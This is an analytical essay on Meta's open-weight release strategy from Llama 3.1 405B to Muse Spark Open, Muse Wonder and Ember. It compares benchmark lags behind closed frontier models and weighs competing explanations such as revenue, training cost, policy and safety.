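*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. For Llama 3.1 405B, the gap is 71 days, counted from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

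Meta was further behind on other tests. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B on WeirdML, a benchmark of hard coding problems. By then, two of Anthropic's models had significantly surpassed GPT-4. Meta had therefore nearly caught up in general ability but not in difficult programming.

Meta's position in April 2026 was very similar. On Epoch's scores, the first closed models to reach Muse Spark's level were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Both came out on 5 February, so Raschka's method gives a lag of 62 days. Like the earlier model, Muse Spark was weaker at coding than in general. Yet Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights after publishing those of the earlier model.

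The comparison is rough because the two lags come from different indexes and Epoch's margin of error for Muse Spark runs from 151 to 164. But the hypothesis holds only if Meta was clearly closer to the top in 2026, and these figures don't show that.

Meta released Llama's weights in 2024 even though it expected to lead the industry soon. Zuckerberg's open source letter that July predicted that Llama would be the most advanced family of models in the industry from the following year. This weakens one defense of the idea that Meta's openness depended on trailing the frontier, which is that whether Meta was catching up matters more than how far behind it was. On that view, Meta had a reason to stop giving models away in April 2026 because it was recovering from Llama 4 and might have expected to lead soon.

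Meta also passed up a good opportunity to undercut the leaders. Muse Spark outscored Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model that appeared 12 days later, by 3.5 points on Epoch's index. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, they would probably have been the best available to download, as Llama 3.1 405B's had been.

### Catching up, and opening a model anyway

On 2 September 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use the version that received this score. Constantin reports that Wang said the model was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding and ahead of every Chinese model.

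If Meta's openness had depended on trailing the frontier, it would probably have stopped opening models at this point. Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3, which fits that explanation. But it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and did so six weeks later, three days after launching the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model.

How close Muse Wonder was to the frontier depends on the date of the ranking and the version of the model. Developers pay to use the ordinary version through Meta's API, while the stronger Muse Wonder Full comes only with a subscription to Muse Code. On 13 October, Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, gave the Full version 56 points, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On 17 October, Lambert placed both Wonder models behind only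 Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

But in the new version of the index ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can have scored at most 50. The ordinary Muse Wonder had 44 on 9 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

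GPT-6 Astra's score rose four points when the index changed its tests, while Muse Wonder Full's fell by at least six. About 60 per cent of the new index comes from tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for. Meta may have tuned its model to public tests, as its conduct on LMArena gives reason to suspect, or the new tests may cover things that rival models do better. Muse Wonder Full still had the best score of any model on GDP.pdf, a long-document reasoning test that was also in the old index.

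If the later ranking is right, Meta was still behind the frontier when it withheld Muse Wonder's weights, as it had been when it withheld Muse Spark's. In October, however, its executives could only have relied on the earlier rankings and their own tests, which suggested that Meta had nearly caught up.

Either way, Meta's rank as a company does not explain why it released Muse Spark Open that week. The model's rank is a better explanation, because Spark Open was 19 points below the leader and could take few of the leader's customers.

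### How far Muse Spark Open was behind

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, a claim that did not cover Chinese models. 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026), a Chinese news article whose headline includes the question "Would it rank only seventh in China?", lists several that beat it.

| Open-weight model | Intelligence Index, mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 |
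| GLM 5.3 | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 |

A single score does not capture the model's strengths in cost and tool use. Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, calculates from the firm's data that the model cost 84 cents per test task, against about two dollars for GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3. Its price per word was almost the same as GLM 5.3's, but it used about half as many words. In Meta's own tests it beat every listed rival at using software tools, scoring 89.2 per cent on the MCP-Atlas benchmark. It trailed in coding, with 76.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against Kimi K3's 85. Aleinikov adds that Meta ran its competitors' models in its own test software, and that the makers of GLM and Kimi report higher coding scores for their models than Meta does.

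Meta's claim was sound when measured against American open models. Riley reports that Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of office tasks, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Lambert estimates that the week's releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He writes that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one.

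Meta held the title of best American open-weight model for less than seven weeks. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and two days later Raschka named it the best American open-weight model. Ergo was then 177 days behind the closed frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model from any country, was 93 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

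Raschka gives no lag for Muse Spark Open, but his figures imply that it was at least 128 days when Meta published the weights. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, had reached Ergo's score by 9 June, and Muse Spark Open scored no higher than Ergo. Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind. Meta's closed models had moved up the rankings since Llama 4, but its best open model was further behind the frontier than its best had been in 2024.

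Open-weight models in general had not fallen nearly as far behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best ones trailed the frontier by three months on average, and in May 2026 it estimated four months. Such estimates depend heavily on which tests are used. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October 2026, the gap between the leading model and the best open model, whose weights were yet to be released, grew from 3 points to 12.

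### Whether Meta opens its second-best model

A narrower hypothesis, that Meta keeps its best model and publishes the next one down, might describe its policy since 2026. It clearly doesn't fit the Llama years, when Meta published the best model it had finished.

It fails there as well if read literally. When Meta published Muse Spark Open, it already had at least three stronger models, Muse Wonder Full, Muse Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3, all of them closed.

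Meta released Muse Ember a few weeks later. It costs 14 cents per test task, about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost, and scores 36 to Muse Wonder's 44. If Meta were protecting only its best work, it could have released Ember's weights, but it offers the model only through its own API and Muse Code.

However, Ember is stronger than Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the old index, but it can have scored at most 32 on the new one, because no model with published weights was above 32 there in late October. Meta therefore published its older, weaker model and kept the newer one, which is also much cheaper. In every case since April 2026, Meta has withheld whatever it was trying to sell and published models that compete only a little with its products, regardless of its rank in the industry.

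That rule was drawn up after the fact from very few releases, so it is unsurprising that it fits them. It does predict that Meta will publish Ember only after it has something better to sell at the same price.

### Other explanations

Several other motives could have produced much the same record, but they would lead Meta to act differently in some circumstances, not all of which have arisen yet.

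| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Trailing the frontier | Meta opens its best model again if it falls behind |
| Income from hosted access | Meta closes any model it can sell, even a weak one |
| Training cost | Meta closes expensive models and opens cheap ones, whatever their rank |
| Chinese firms building on Llama | Meta hides its methods or tries to keep Chinese firms from using its models |
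| American policy | American companies open models together when Washington favours it |
| Demand for cheap models | Meta opens the models that are cheapest to run |
| Safety | Meta withholds models according to their dangerous abilities, whatever they would earn |

Income from hosted access explains the most cases. It accounts for the closed Ember, which is neither near the frontier nor obviously dangerous, and for Muse Wonder, which Meta sells access to at $4 per million input tokens. It also fits the licence of Muse Spark Open, which requires large resellers to reach an agreement with Meta. The day after the release, five hosting companies were all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Agreements with Meta might explain the identical prices, though competitors also copy one another. The first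 Muse Spark fits less well, because it brought in little or nothing at launch. Meta must have been thinking of later income, as Bloomberg's sources had suggested.

Training cost alone did not stop Meta from releasing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Across the industry, though, cost looks like a persuasive explanation for keeping models closed. Epoch estimates that the leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimates for closed models start at 1.5 × 10²⁵ and go far higher, although it labels many of these speculative. Cost may have mattered more to Meta in 2026, when its capital spending was on course to be about twice the previous year's.

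Meta followed Muse Spark with Muse Spark Open, which anyone in China can download, a prospect that Wang welcomed. That does not fit the idea that Meta closed Muse Spark because Chinese firms had learned from Llama, though Meta's silence about Muse Spark's size and design does.

American policy may have influenced when Meta returned to open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated and declined a ban in the same six weeks that a major American laboratory, evidently Meta, began publishing weights again. SiliconANGLE reports that Zuckerberg had asked the government to remove obstacles to open models in an essay that August, a request that would have been less convincing if Meta had no open models of its own. Meta was also part of a wider movement, as Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection and Amazon announced or published open models between July and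 December. Policy does not explain why Meta kept its best models closed, and rising demand for open models could have prompted all four companies to act regardless of policy.

Muse Spark Open suits the demand for cheap models because it was the cheapest of its class to run. But Ember is far cheaper, and Meta runs it on its own servers for the customers who want it. Meta evidently doesn't think it needs open weights to meet this demand.

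Safety is harder to assess. Muse Spark was probably high-risk before safeguards, and no open-weight model seems to have matched it in April, so releasing its weights then might have given attackers something new. By October several open Chinese models outscored Muse Spark Open, which should have reduced the harm its release could add. There may be good reason to hold back the newest models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, only matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the one in general ability, so publishing a frontier model might help hackers more than its overall score suggests. This doesn't explain Ember unless it has a dangerous ability that Meta has not mentioned.

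### Other companies, and the next test

Comparing Meta with its rivals partly tests whether its openness depended on trailing the frontier, because they made similar choices from different positions. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. Epoch gives gpt-oss-120b 141 points and GPT-5 150. OpenAI was among the leaders and Meta had been trying to catch up, yet both released an open model within days of a much stronger closed one.

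Alibaba trailed the frontier in September 2025 but still kept a model closed, offering Qwen3-Max only through an API. Qwen3-Max scored 145, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 146 for a smaller Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had already published. Alibaba may have been protecting its more expensive model, though not its most capable one, since Epoch estimates that Qwen3-Max took three times as much computation to train as the smaller model. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, also trailed the frontier but published the weights of its best model. Trailing evidently makes full openness more attractive to some companies, but it does not determine whether they choose it.

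These comparisons cannot isolate Meta's motive. Meta made its main policy change only once, between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026. In those 12 months it also replaced the leaders of its AI work, greatly increased its spending, and began planning to sell access to its models, while Chinese companies took over the open-weight field. Any of these could have caused the change, and nine releases by one company are too few to separate their effects. Meta may also have had several motives rather than one.

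What Meta does next with Muse Wonder could help show why it withholds weights. It has not released the model's weights, although Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since 4 November, scored 46 on the new index, two points more than the ordinary Muse Wonder. If Meta publishes Muse Wonder while it is still the company's best model, the trailing hypothesis will look much stronger. If Meta waits until a successor is on sale, income is the better explanation. Keeping the weights private even after Meta has stopped selling the model would point to safety, particularly if Meta published test results to support that explanation.
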